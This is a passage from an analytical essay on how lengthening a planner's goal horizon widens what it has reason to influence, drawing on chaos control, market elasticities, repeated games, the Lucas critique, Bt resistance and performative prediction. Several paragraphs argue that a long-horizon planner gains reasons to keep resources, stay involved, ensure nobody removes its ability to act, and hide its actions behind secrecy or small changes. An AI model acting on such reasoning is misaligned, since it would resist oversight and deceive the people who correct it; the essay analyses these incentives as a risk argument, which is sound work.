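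Their method also resembles a calculation for steering the weather, because it finds a small change to the present that would produce a desired sequence of weather. Inside GraphCast this works for weeks. A planner would have to apply the calculated change to the real atmosphere, which differs from the model, and the test with Pangu-Weather shows how much of its effect a change can lose within four days when it is transferred to a different system. The planner would also need to change temperatures and winds all over the globe.

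### Large effects that a planner cannot aim

Suppose the bakery manager can open the door at seven o'clock or a minute later. The two choices disturb the air slightly differently. If the difference grows as chaos theory suggests, the choice may eventually determine whether it rains on a Saturday two months later, and rain could cost the bakery far more than one per cent of that day's takings. The door is then in the causal footprint of that Saturday's sales, and the dependence is material. The manager controls the door, but he has no idea which choice would bring sunshine, so his expected takings are the same either way and he has no reason to prefer one.

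Chaos therefore widens possible and material dependence but destroys steerable dependence. A causal influence diagram would show a path from the door to the takings, but the manager would have no reason to use it. Step 5 of the argument, that a long-horizon goal gives a planner reasons to steer more of the world, depends on influences that the planner can aim. Extending the horizon beyond the first week or two adds very few influences of this kind that pass through the weather.

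Many influences on a ten-year goal don't depend on anything as chaotic as the weather. New housing near the bakery brings customers in most kinds of weather. The manager can also rely on averages, such as July being warmer than January, even when a particular day is too far ahead to predict. A planner can also change average outcomes, for instance by putting up an awning so that rain keeps fewer customers away.

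### The case for a ceiling on prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power could predict. It would still have to obey the laws of physics, so it couldn't measure anything with perfect precision. Its instruments would have limits, outside forces would disturb whatever it studied, and heat and quantum effects would add uncertainty at small scales. In a chaotic system, these small uncertainties grow until they overwhelm the prediction, and more intelligence can't supply the missing information.

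Their example of extreme precision is a measurement of the electron's magnetism to nine significant digits. If a planner knew the whole atmosphere to one part in a billion and errors doubled every day, the errors would still reach full size in 30 days. Barak and Edelman also use chaos to argue that extra intelligence helps less over long horizons.

Heninger and Johnson argue that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably also unpredictable, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. They also accept that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, and that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. In more complicated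 cases, though, the averages also change unpredictably.

The argument is convincing for exact predictions of chaotic systems but weaker for manipulation, which rarely needs them. A salesman can rely on most customers responding to a discount without knowing what a particular customer will think at a particular moment. In the online discussion of the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argues that people are already easy to manipulate and that many human manipulators are good at it without any special power of prediction.

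### Plans that do not need the forecast

Other commenters in the same discussion accept the ceiling but deny that it limits planners much. One argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Engineers can build a bridge that will survive the weather on a given day in ten years without predicting that weather, as long as they know how strong the wind can get.

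Another reply is that a planner can correct course as it goes. People deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever comes. A commenter gives the example of pinball, where the ball's bounces soon make its path unpredictable. An expert player keeps the ball where he can hit it again and avoids the parts of the table where he would lose control, rather than calculating the ball's path for the whole game.

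These replies weaken the ceiling as a safety argument. People build railways and run pension funds despite the same unpredictability, so it does not rule out long-term planning. The ceiling would protect people from a more capable planner only if every way of reaching its goal required a prediction the planner could not make, which Heninger and Johnson do not claim.

### Control by small nudges

Chaos can make a system easier to control, because a small push has a large effect. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to exploit this. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular patterns of motion that it cannot maintain by itself. A controller waits for the system to approach one of these patterns, then holds it there with repeated small adjustments.

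Suppose a system's distance from such a pattern doubles at every step, and a controller can measure that distance to within 0.001. If the controller measures once and then leaves the system alone, an undetected distance of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. If it instead measures at every step and applies a push that cancels twice the measured distance, only twice the measurement error remains, so the distance stays within 0.002 from then on. After the first correction, no push needs to be larger than 0.006. The controller never has to predict more than one step ahead, but if it stops, the distance can exceed 1 within nine steps.

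One commenter concludes that chaotic systems are steerable, since someone with good enough measurements and a good enough model can control them with very weak influence. Others reply that this works only with continued intervention, because a planner who loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Other agents can also cancel the effect of a small push if they observe the system more often and react faster than the planner, and they can make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers.

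Step 4 therefore needs a qualification. Where influences pass through chaotic systems, a planner cannot bring about a distant result with one well-chosen action now, but it may still do so by staying involved. This fits the claim in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system which reaches distant goals must keep steering back towards them. A long-horizon planner that cannot foresee which problems will arise has reason to keep money in reserve, keep watching, and make sure nobody takes away its ability to act. A planner whose goal ends tomorrow can usually rely on today's forecast, so it gains much less from these precautions.

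## How markets adjust in the short run and the long run

Influences also travel through markets, and a planner can often direct these more accurately than influences on the weather, because economists can estimate how buyers and sellers respond to a change in price. In the network models, delays arose because an influence had to pass through every node on its way. In markets, news of a price change can cross the world in a second, but much of the response takes years because people first have to build factories, learn trades or move house. Economists distinguish the short run from the long run by what people have had time to change.

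### What has time to change

The price of fish on a given day depends almost entirely on how much the fishmongers have on their slabs and how many people want it. In *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), the British economist Alfred Marshall asks what happens to that price if a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two. Fishing wages rise, sailors stay at home to fish instead of joining a ship, and owners send out old boats and vessels built for other work. This extra supply is expensive, so the price stays above its old level. If people instead lose their taste for meat permanently, there is time to build new boats and train more fishermen. Marshall thought the price might then fall below its old level, because boatbuilding and net-making would be cheaper on a larger scale. But if the fishing grounds began to run out of fish, boats would have to go farther and the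 cost could rise.

A bakery adjusts in similar stages. Within a day, it can change its prices but not the number of loaves it baked that morning. Within weeks, it can change its staff's hours and its stock of flour. Over several years, it can install a second oven or move to another street, and rivals can open or close. Over a generation, the town's population and the technology of baking can change too. Marshall drew no sharp line between these periods, partly because different things adjust at different speeds. For example, printers in his day could buy presses much faster than they could find skilled typesetters.

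The longer the period, the more slow influences an analyst has to include. Marshall warned that over a generation even indirect influences can have great effects if they build up. But some fast influences can be left out, such as a one-day power cut when a bakery's goal covers a whole year. Marshall leaves the weather out of his longer-period fishing problems because good and bad days soon cancel out.

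### A firm's hiring

Suppose a firm with capital *K* (its machines) and labour *L* produces K^0.3·L^0.6 units of output. It is too small to affect the price of its product *p*, the wage *w* or the rental price of capital *r*. To maximise profit, it hires until the output added by the last worker is worth exactly the wage. If it cannot yet change its capital, this means that

0.6 · p · K^0.3 · L^(−0.4) = w, so L = (0.6 · p · K^0.3 / w)^2.5.

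The elasticity of hiring to the wage, which is the percentage change in hiring for a 1 per cent rise in the wage, is therefore −2.5. The rental price does not appear in the formula, so the elasticity of hiring to the rental price is 0.

Once the firm can change its capital, it also rents machines until the output added by the last machine is worth the rental price. Solving both conditions together gives

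L = constant · p^10 · w^(−7) · r^(−3).

| Elasticity of hiring to | Capital fixed | Capital free |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.5 | −7 |
| Price of the product | 2.5 | 10 |
| Rental price of capital | 0 | −3 |

Most of the effect of a wage rise on hiring comes through capital. A 1 per cent wage rise reduces hiring by about 2.5 per cent at first. It later leads the firm to cut its capital by about 6 per cent. With fewer machines, each worker adds less output, so hiring falls by another 4.5 per cent.

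In the long run, the footprint also includes the market for machines. Suppose a town council wants the firm to employ as many people as possible. The council can ignore that market until the firm can change its machines. After that, a 10 per cent rise in the rental price of machines reduces hiring by about 25 per cent, so the council's success depends on interest rates, the price of steel and anything else that affects the cost of machines.

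These elasticities are large because the exponents add up to 0.9, so doubling both inputs nearly doubles output. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.5, the wage elasticity would be −2 with capital fixed and −3.5 with capital free, and the long-run elasticity to the rental price would be −1.5. The sizes depend on the assumed exponents, but long-run labor demand depends on the rental price with either set.

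A goal about profit gives a different result from a goal about jobs, because being able to adjust capital makes the firm's hiring more sensitive to the wage but its profit less sensitive. With the original exponents, out of every £100 of revenue the firm pays £60 to workers and £30 for capital, and keeps £10 as profit. If the wage rises by 10 per cent, that profit falls to £4.67 while capital is fixed and recovers to £5.64 once the firm can adjust it.

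### The Le Chatelier principle

The pattern in the wage elasticities is an example of the Le Chatelier principle, which economists borrowed from the physical sciences. Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, considered the original vague and restated it as an exact theorem about maximising problems. In economics, it means a buyer responds less to a price change when some of their other choices are fixed. Rationing, for example, makes demand less sensitive to price.

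Samuelson's version applies to small price changes from a long-run equilibrium. It uses compensated demand, which leaves out the effect of a price change on the buyer's purchasing power. Under these conditions, the long-run response to a good's own price is at least as large as the short-run response.

The principle can fail for large changes. Suppose a bakery can make £1,000 worth of bread a week with either two bakers, or one baker and a mixer that costs £350 a week to rent. At a weekly wage of £300, its profit is £400 with two bakers and £350 with the mixer, so it employs two bakers. If the wage rises to £520, two bakers cost more than the bread is worth, and the bakery closes until it can get a mixer. It then reopens with one baker and makes a profit of £130. Employment therefore falls by two bakers in the short run but by only one in the long run.

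*The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extends the principle to large price changes and to ordinary, uncompensated demand. The extension requires the input that is fixed in the short run to be either a complement to the other input throughout the relevant range or a substitute for it throughout that range. If machines and workers are complements, a higher wage leads the firm to use fewer machines, which makes workers less useful. If they are substitutes, it leads the firm to use more machines, which replace workers. In both cases, the later change in machines reduces hiring further. The bakery doesn't meet the condition because the mixer replaces the second baker but makes it worthwhile to employ the first.

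The principle supports step 3 of the argument, that enough influences stay large, but only for influences that already mattered in the short run. It does not show that new influences will appear, as the rental price did. It also describes a single firm or buyer that takes prices as given, although *LeChatelier-Samuelson principle in games and pass-through of shocks* (Alexandrov and Bedre-Defolie, 2017) extends it to certain games in which rivals adjust too.

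### Measured responses to fuel prices and tariffs

When petrol becomes more expensive, drivers can drive less at once, but buying a more economical car or moving closer to work takes longer. *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016) combined nearly 2,000 estimates from 416 papers written between 1990 and 2014. After removing the most extreme 5 per cent of estimates and adjusting for differences between studies, it found an average price elasticity of −0.22 in the short run and −0.65 in the long run for energy, and −0.23 and −0.72 for petrol. A 10 per cent rise in the petrol price therefore reduces consumption by about 2 per cent at first and 7 per cent eventually. With a materiality threshold of 5 per cent, the price rise has a material effect on petrol consumption only in the long run.

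The exact size of each response is less certain than the difference between the short run and the long run. Researchers rarely publish estimates that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, which makes the published average too large. Labandeira and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Havranek, Irsova and Janda that corrected for this bias and found petrol elasticities of only −0.09 in the short run and −0.31 in the long run, so the long-run response was still more than three times as large. Estimates also depend on the method used. Before adjustment, long-run estimates averaged −0.86 in studies that compared different places or households at one time, but −0.45 in studies that followed changes over time.

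*The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) measures the same response year by year, using tariffs in 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018. Governments sometimes raise tariffs in response to a surge of imports, so a simple comparison of tariffs and imports would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Boehm and colleagues used the rule that World Trade Organization members generally have to charge each other the same tariff unless they have a special trade agreement. When a country changes this tariff, perhaps because of a large supplier, the change also applies to small suppliers whose exports probably did not cause it. They compared imports from these small suppliers with imports from countries whose special agreements exempted them from the change.

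Boehm and colleagues found that the elasticity of import value with respect to tariffs was −0.76 after one year, −1.02 after three, −1.24 after five and −2.12 after ten. A tariff change that adds 1 per cent to the price of an import thus reduces the value of imports by about 0.8 per cent after a year and 2 per cent after a decade. The estimates level off between years seven and ten, and the researchers infer that exporters find rapid adjustment costly.

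The differences between products also grow with time. After one year, the elasticities for broad product groups range from about −0.5 to −1.5. In the long run, they range from −0.75 to about −5, with textiles and leather goods among the most responsive. A planner who knows only the average response can therefore make larger errors about a particular product in the long run, even though the response is larger and more useful by then.

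### When the rest of the economy adjusts

The trade estimates are partial elasticities, which hold constant the importing country's overall demand for a product and the exporters' costs, although a tariff can change both. A general-equilibrium analysis also lets prices and wages across the economy adjust, and its results can be much smaller.

In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, paid for by a tax, in a model of the United States economy of the mid-1980s. With wages held fixed, as in studies that compare students facing different tuition fees, college attendance rose by 5.3 per cent. When wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46 per cent, because having more graduates lowered their wages relative to other workers' and made college less worth attending.

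In the same model, adjustment across the economy shrank the subsidy's effect on attendance but extended its effects to many people whose decisions about college did not change. With a $5,000 subsidy, about 97 per cent of people made the same choice as before. Before counting the extra tax and the subsidy itself, those who stayed out of college gained about $9,500 in lifetime earnings because their skills became scarcer, while those who would have gone anyway lost about $7,700. After taxes and subsidies, both groups ended up within about $400 of where they started.

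This example does not fit the simple pattern of small effects in the short run and large ones in the long run. If students in the model assume that wages will stay the same, attendance at first rises by nearly as much as the fixed-wage estimate, and the effect later shrinks. If they foresee the fall in graduate wages, the effect is small from the start. These figures come from a simulation, so they show how large such adjustments could be under the model's assumptions, not the measured effects of a real subsidy.

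Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used data on US cities from 1983 to 2003. They found that when a city's interstate highway lane length grew by 10 per cent, the distance people drove also grew by about 10 per cent, so the traffic on each lane stayed about the same. The extra driving came from current residents, commercial vehicles and people moving to the city, with little of it diverted from other roads.

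Duranton and Turner conclude that building more interstate highways or major urban roads is unlikely to relieve congestion on them, although the evidence for urban roads is weaker. An engineer who wants to reduce congestion in the month after a lane opens may still have good reason to build it. Over many years, the possible footprint of congestion is wider because it includes decisions to move to the city. But the lane may do little to reduce congestion over that period, even though it changes where people live and how firms deliver their goods.

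### When competition makes the long run simpler

Long-run adjustment can remove an influence from a goal's material footprint. Suppose anyone can open a bakery, and a loaf costs £2 to make, including a normal return for the owner, however many loaves the town's bakeries produce. A new office block brings more customers, and the price rises to £2.50. New bakeries then open and increase the supply until the price returns to £2. In the long run, the price of bread depends on the cost of making it, and demand has no effect as long as people still want some bread at that price. Marshall treats constant cost as an extreme case, but he concludes that, in general, the longer the period, the more cost matters to prices relative to demand.

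A standard supply and demand calculation shows how demand's effect on price fades over time. Suppose customers want 10 per cent more bread at any given price, and the price elasticity of demand is −1. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage increase in production for a 1 per cent rise in price, and it grows as bakeries have more time to expand and new ones open. The price rises by about 10/(*s* + 1) per cent, and the quantity sold by *s* times as much.

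| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 1% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

As supply becomes more responsive, demand drops out of the material footprint of a goal about the price of bread and enters that of a goal about the quantity sold. Whether adjustment widens or narrows a footprint depends partly on what the goal is about. Adjustment widens the footprint when something that has become free to change responds to an outside market and also affects the goal, as the firm's capital did. It narrows the footprint when the response continues until it cancels the original change, as when new bakeries open until the price returns to its earlier level. Only the material footprint narrows, because a longer horizon does not remove any causal paths.

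Even where demand no longer affects the long-run price, costs still do, and so do the distant influences on the price of flour. Costs may also change with demand. If the new bakeries have to compete for a few good sites, higher demand raises rents, and the long-run price depends on demand again.

The result also requires entry to stay free, which a planner may be able to prevent. If a bakery manager's goal is this month's profit and a rival would need a year to open, he gains nothing by keeping the rival out. If his goal is profit over ten years, new bakeries could remove most of the extra profit that the office block brings him, so he has a reason to persuade the planning committee to refuse them permission.

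## How other people and organisations respond

A rival who opens a bakery because bread has become expensive is responding to the price, and needn't know who raised it. Other responses are directed at a particular person or organisation. If the bakery manager starts giving away coffee with every loaf, the owner of the café next door may see the offer, expect it to continue, and start selling bread. Such responses depend on what other people think the planner will do next, which takes them time to work out.

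### When an old forecast stops working

Every afternoon at five, the manager halves the price of any bread he has left. In the first week it sells to passers-by, and the extra takings are all gain. His regular customers soon work out that he does this every day, and after two months some people who used to buy at noon wait until five. He could not have predicted this from his sales records from before the discount, because nobody then had a reason to wait. His estimate of what the discount would earn is therefore wrong for the year, even though it is accurate for the first day.

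The American economist Robert Lucas made this problem the basis of a general criticism of economic forecasting, now called the Lucas critique. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations in these models describe decisions by firms and consumers, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old equations no longer describe their decisions.

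One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Forecasters typically assumed that firms would expect any credit to be permanent, but the credit was meant to encourage investment during a slump, so firms had good reason to expect it to end. In his figures, capital costs a firm 14 per cent a year and a machine wears out at 15 per cent a year. A £100 machine costs the firm £114 including the cost of capital and is worth £85 at the end of the year, so a year's use costs £29.

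A permanent credit of 10 per cent reduces the price of a new machine to £90. It also reduces the value of a year-old machine to £76.50, since anyone can buy a new one at the lower price. A year's use now costs £26.10, a saving of £2.90. If the firm is sure the credit will be gone next year, it pays £90 and still ends up with a machine worth £85. A year's use then costs £17.60, and the saving is £11.40, nearly four times as large.

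Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms also hold back while this credit is off, because its return would reduce the value of the machines they already own. When the government switches it on, the amount of capital firms want rises about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. This ratio comes from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce it somewhat.

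Lucas accepted that the same models could forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, which works while people adapt slowly. A short horizon doesn't remove the problem entirely, because some responses are immediate. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people immediately spend a larger share of what they have left because they expect their income to recover. Keynesian economists questioned how much the critique explained of the rise in both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s. The argument shows that a change of policy can invalidate a forecast, but estimating the size of the error requires evidence about each case.

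### Why the future matters in a repeated game

Game theory shows how a longer horizon can bring another person's future behaviour into a goal's footprint. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

The bakery and its flour wholesaler could face this problem. Each week the wholesaler sends flour and the bakery sends payment, before either can check what the other has sent. If both are honest, each gains £300. If only one cheats, by sending stale flour or a bad cheque, the cheat gains £500 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains £100. When they trade only once, each gains more by cheating, getting £500 instead of £300 if the other is honest and £100 instead of nothing if the other cheats, and the manager has no reason to consider how the wholesaler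 will behave next week.

If they trade every week, the wholesaler can retaliate. In the simplest case, it is honest until the bakery cheats and then cheats for ever. Let *T* be the gain from cheating an honest partner, *R* the gain when both are honest and *P* the gain when both cheat. Game theorists usually write the discount factor as δ instead of γ. With one step a week, permanent honesty is worth

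R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

Cheating now brings *T* once and *P* in every later week, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Honesty is at least as good if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T−P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, in hundreds of pounds, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth £3,000 and cheating £1,400. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth £429 and cheating £543. The threshold also depends on the punishment. If the wholesaler retaliates for only one week, cheating gains the bakery £200 now and costs it £200 next week, so any discounting makes cheating pay.

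A long horizon may not encourage honesty if both sides know when it ends. In theory, a year of trade with a fixed end produces no more honesty than a single exchange. If both sides know that week 52 is their last, neither has a reason to be honest that week, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both will cheat in week 52 whatever happens in week 51, so neither has a reason to be honest in week 51 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

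In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó tested the effect of an open-ended future in the laboratory. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a random draw decided whether the same pair would play again, so δ was the probability of another round. He ran games of fixed length as controls. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced cheating, and the size of the effect closely matched the theory. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if the future was too short to support it.

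A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat every week, cheating is the best reply at any discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where the theory allows it, but that the theory alone does not determine which possible outcome will occur. This complicates step 4 of the argument, that a capable planner can foresee and use distant influences. The longer horizon gives the manager a way to influence the wholesaler, but it also makes the wholesaler's behaviour harder to predict from the payoffs alone.

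### Trading signals after publication

Financial markets provide some of the best measurements of how long others take to respond. Economists have published many signals that predict which shares will outperform. Once investors know about a signal, they can buy those shares, which raises the price and leaves less profit for anyone who trades on the signal later.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 signals from 80 studies. For most signals, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. In the years the original studies covered, these portfolios earned an average of 0.58 per cent a month. Returns were 26 per cent lower than this between the end of those years and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

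Part of the original return was probably luck, because researchers tend to publish the signals that look strongest. That luck should not continue beyond the original data, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most it could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. Trading in the affected shares also rose after publication.

The response took years. On average, a study was published 56 months after its data ended. Returns then stayed at about their pre-publication level for two years and fell further in the third, although McLean and Pontiff warn that the year-by-year estimates are less reliable. A fund that counts only this quarter's profit can treat the returns from a newly published signal as fixed, but its profit over ten years depends on who else learns of the signal and how much money they invest in it.

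Whether journals cause the decline is less clear. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for those that predicted returns in the periods that published studies covered. After those periods, the selected ratios kept 51 per cent of their returns, against 53 per cent for the published signals, and the two groups declined at a similar speed. Investors may have found the patterns without journals, or cheaper trading may have eroded them all. But the search also found many of the themes in the published research, so publication could have weakened some of these ratios too.

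The timing of the decline suggests that much of it is real. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns are down by about 25 per cent three years after the original data end, 40 per cent after five years and 50 per cent after ten. A lucky result would fade within months, so the paper attributes 38 of the 50 percentage points to a fall in the returns investors could expect. The evidence for a large, slow change is therefore stronger than the evidence that publication triggers it.

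The decline also seems to be growing. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 signals and found that the later a signal was published, the more its return relative to risk fell afterwards, with the loss growing by about five percentage points for each later year of publication. More investors may now be looking for such signals, but later researchers may also have published more flukes.

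### Insects and engineered crops

Evolution can defeat a strategy without anyone noticing the strategy or working out the policy behind it. Since 1996, farmers have planted crops engineered to make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. A few insects carry a gene variant that helps them survive on these crops. They leave more offspring than the others, so the variant spreads. By 2016, entomologists had documented 16 cases in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective in the field. The first evidence came on average about five years after farmers in the region began planting the crop, ranging from less than a year to ten years.

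*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) reviewed 73 cases, each covering one pest species, one country and one Bt toxin. Cases of resistance that reduced a crop's effectiveness rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In 30 other cases the pests had not become less susceptible, and the remaining 17 showed early signs of resistance.

Much of the difference depends on genetics and on what else farmers plant. If one gene copy in a thousand confers resistance and an insect needs two copies to survive, about one insect in a million survives on the crop. If a single copy is enough, about two in a thousand survive, or some 2,000 times as many. Farmers can slow the spread of resistance by growing ordinary plants nearby as a refuge. The refuge produces many susceptible insects, and the rare survivors from the Bt crop mostly mate with them. Their offspring have only one resistant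 copy and die on the Bt crop if survival takes two.

*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) compared resistant insects from laboratory strains. Where the species had overcome a Bt crop in the field, resistant insects survived on the crop 76 per cent as well as on ordinary plants, compared with 43 per cent where it had not. On ordinary food, resistance also seemed to reduce the insects' fitness less where it had spread (14 per cent) than where it had not (30 per cent), but this difference depends on leaving out one species.

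Because resistance takes years to appear, farmers and seed companies with short horizons have little reason to prevent it. A refuge of non-Bt plants feeds pests this season, and a company can sell more Bt seed this year if nobody plants one. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency treats the Bt toxins in crops as a public good. It requires a plan for managing resistance before a company can register a Bt crop for sale, as *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* describes. A seed company's ten-year profit therefore depends on insect genetics and the agency's decisions, which may not affect this month's sales of a crop already on the market.

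### Who responds, and to what

Responses widen a footprint only where others have a reason and the means to react. People also have to notice, though insects can respond without noticing. If the bakery manager raises the price of one kind of roll by a penny, probably nobody will react, even in ten years. If he sells all his bread at a loss to drive out the shop down the road, its owner will find out within a day and may complain to the competition authority.

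The evidence fits this pattern. McLean and Pontiff found that returns declined most for the signals whose original returns were highest, as would happen if investors put more money into the most profitable opportunities. Signals that require costly trades, such as those in small and rarely traded shares, kept more of their returns. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median signal earned about 0.48 per cent a month across all shares up to 2005, but only 0.07 per cent among large companies' shares after 2005. Part of that gap is due to the different period and part to the difference between small and large companies. The average area planted with Bt crops was about five times as large in the second decade as in the first, and more than four times as many new cases of resistance appeared.

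Planners also have a reason to hide what they are doing, because others respond to what they notice. A manager who wants high sales tomorrow gains little by keeping a new recipe secret, since no rival could copy it in time. If he wants high sales over the next ten years, he may gain a lot from secrecy, or from a series of changes too small for anyone to bother about.

When other people can profit by reacting, their responses support step 3, the claim that enough distant influences stay large. But a response can undo much of what the planner achieved. For example, after a fund discovers a profitable signal, other investors may trade on it until the profit disappears. The fund's long-run profit then depends more on those investors and less on its own discovery.

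### Contracts and rules

A contract can keep other people's conduct predictable even years ahead. With a ten-year lease, the bakery manager knows what his rent will be in year eight, although he cannot say what the café will be selling next spring. As long as both sides keep to the lease, changes in the landlord's finances or mood do not materially affect the rent.

A contract can also give people a reason to be honest when they don't expect a long future together. If a court would fine either the bakery or the wholesaler £250 for cheating, cheating an honest partner brings £250, while honesty would bring £300. Cheating a cheat loses £150, while honesty would break even. Honesty is then better even in a single exchange, at any discount factor. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that cooperation in a large population, where people often deal with strangers, depends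 on what people know about one another and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Courts and credit records provide some of that information and some of those rewards and punishments.

Lucas drew a similar conclusion about government policy. He thought economists could estimate the effects of a tax credit well if it followed a stable, well-understood rule, because firms and forecasters would then expect the same thing. If a government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, firms discover the policy only gradually, and nobody can reliably forecast how they will respond.

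Step 4 is therefore more plausible where stable rules govern the people a planner depends on. Courts, regulators and legislators write and enforce those rules, so they become part of the footprint of a long-horizon goal. The bakery manager cannot know which rivals he will face in eight years, but he can foresee that his lease will expire in ten, so he has reason to start building a good relationship with the landlord well before then.

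## Forecasts that change what they predict

Stable rules help forecasters because people plan around them. People also plan around forecasts, and if enough of them act on a forecast, they can change the outcome. Suppose the local paper reports that a profitable bakery is about to close. Customers stop ordering birthday cakes in advance, the wholesaler demands payment before delivery, and the bakery goes out of business. If the paper instead forecasts a long queue on Saturday, enough customers may stay away to prevent one.

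The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with an invented run on a bank, but according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. A forecast is self-defeating if people who believe it act in ways that make it false, as with the queue.

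### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

In 1954, Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him by arguing that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose 40 people queue at the bakery if the newspaper forecasts no queue, and each person added to the forecast keeps one customer away. A forecast of 10 brings 30 people and a forecast of 30 brings 10, but a forecast of 20 is correct because it brings 20.

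The general argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve must start on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no outcome is below 0, and end on or below it at the right edge, because no outcome is above 1. A curve without jumps therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

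If the curve has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, none exists if all 40 customers come whenever the forecast is below 20 and nobody comes otherwise. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

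### Models that change their own data

Machine learning has traditionally assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Once someone puts a model with settings θ to use, the data follow a distribution D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ). Since θ determines both the predictions and the data, a forecaster can reduce this error in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which is fitting the data as they are, and steering, which is moving the data to where they are easier to predict.

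A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1−ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1−2ε).

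Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, and heads comes up 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is wrong by nearly seven percentage points, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated forecast moves the probability of heads further from 50 per cent, which makes each flip easier to predict and reduces the squared error by more than the exaggeration adds.

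### When retraining settles down

Most forecasters don't know how people will react, so they retrain their models on recent data. In the bakery example, this means publishing yesterday's queue as today's forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0, the queues alternate between 40 and 0, and the forecaster never finds the correct answer of 20. If 30 people came at a forecast of 0 and each person in the forecast deterred only half a customer, the queues would be 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75, moving closer to 20 each time.

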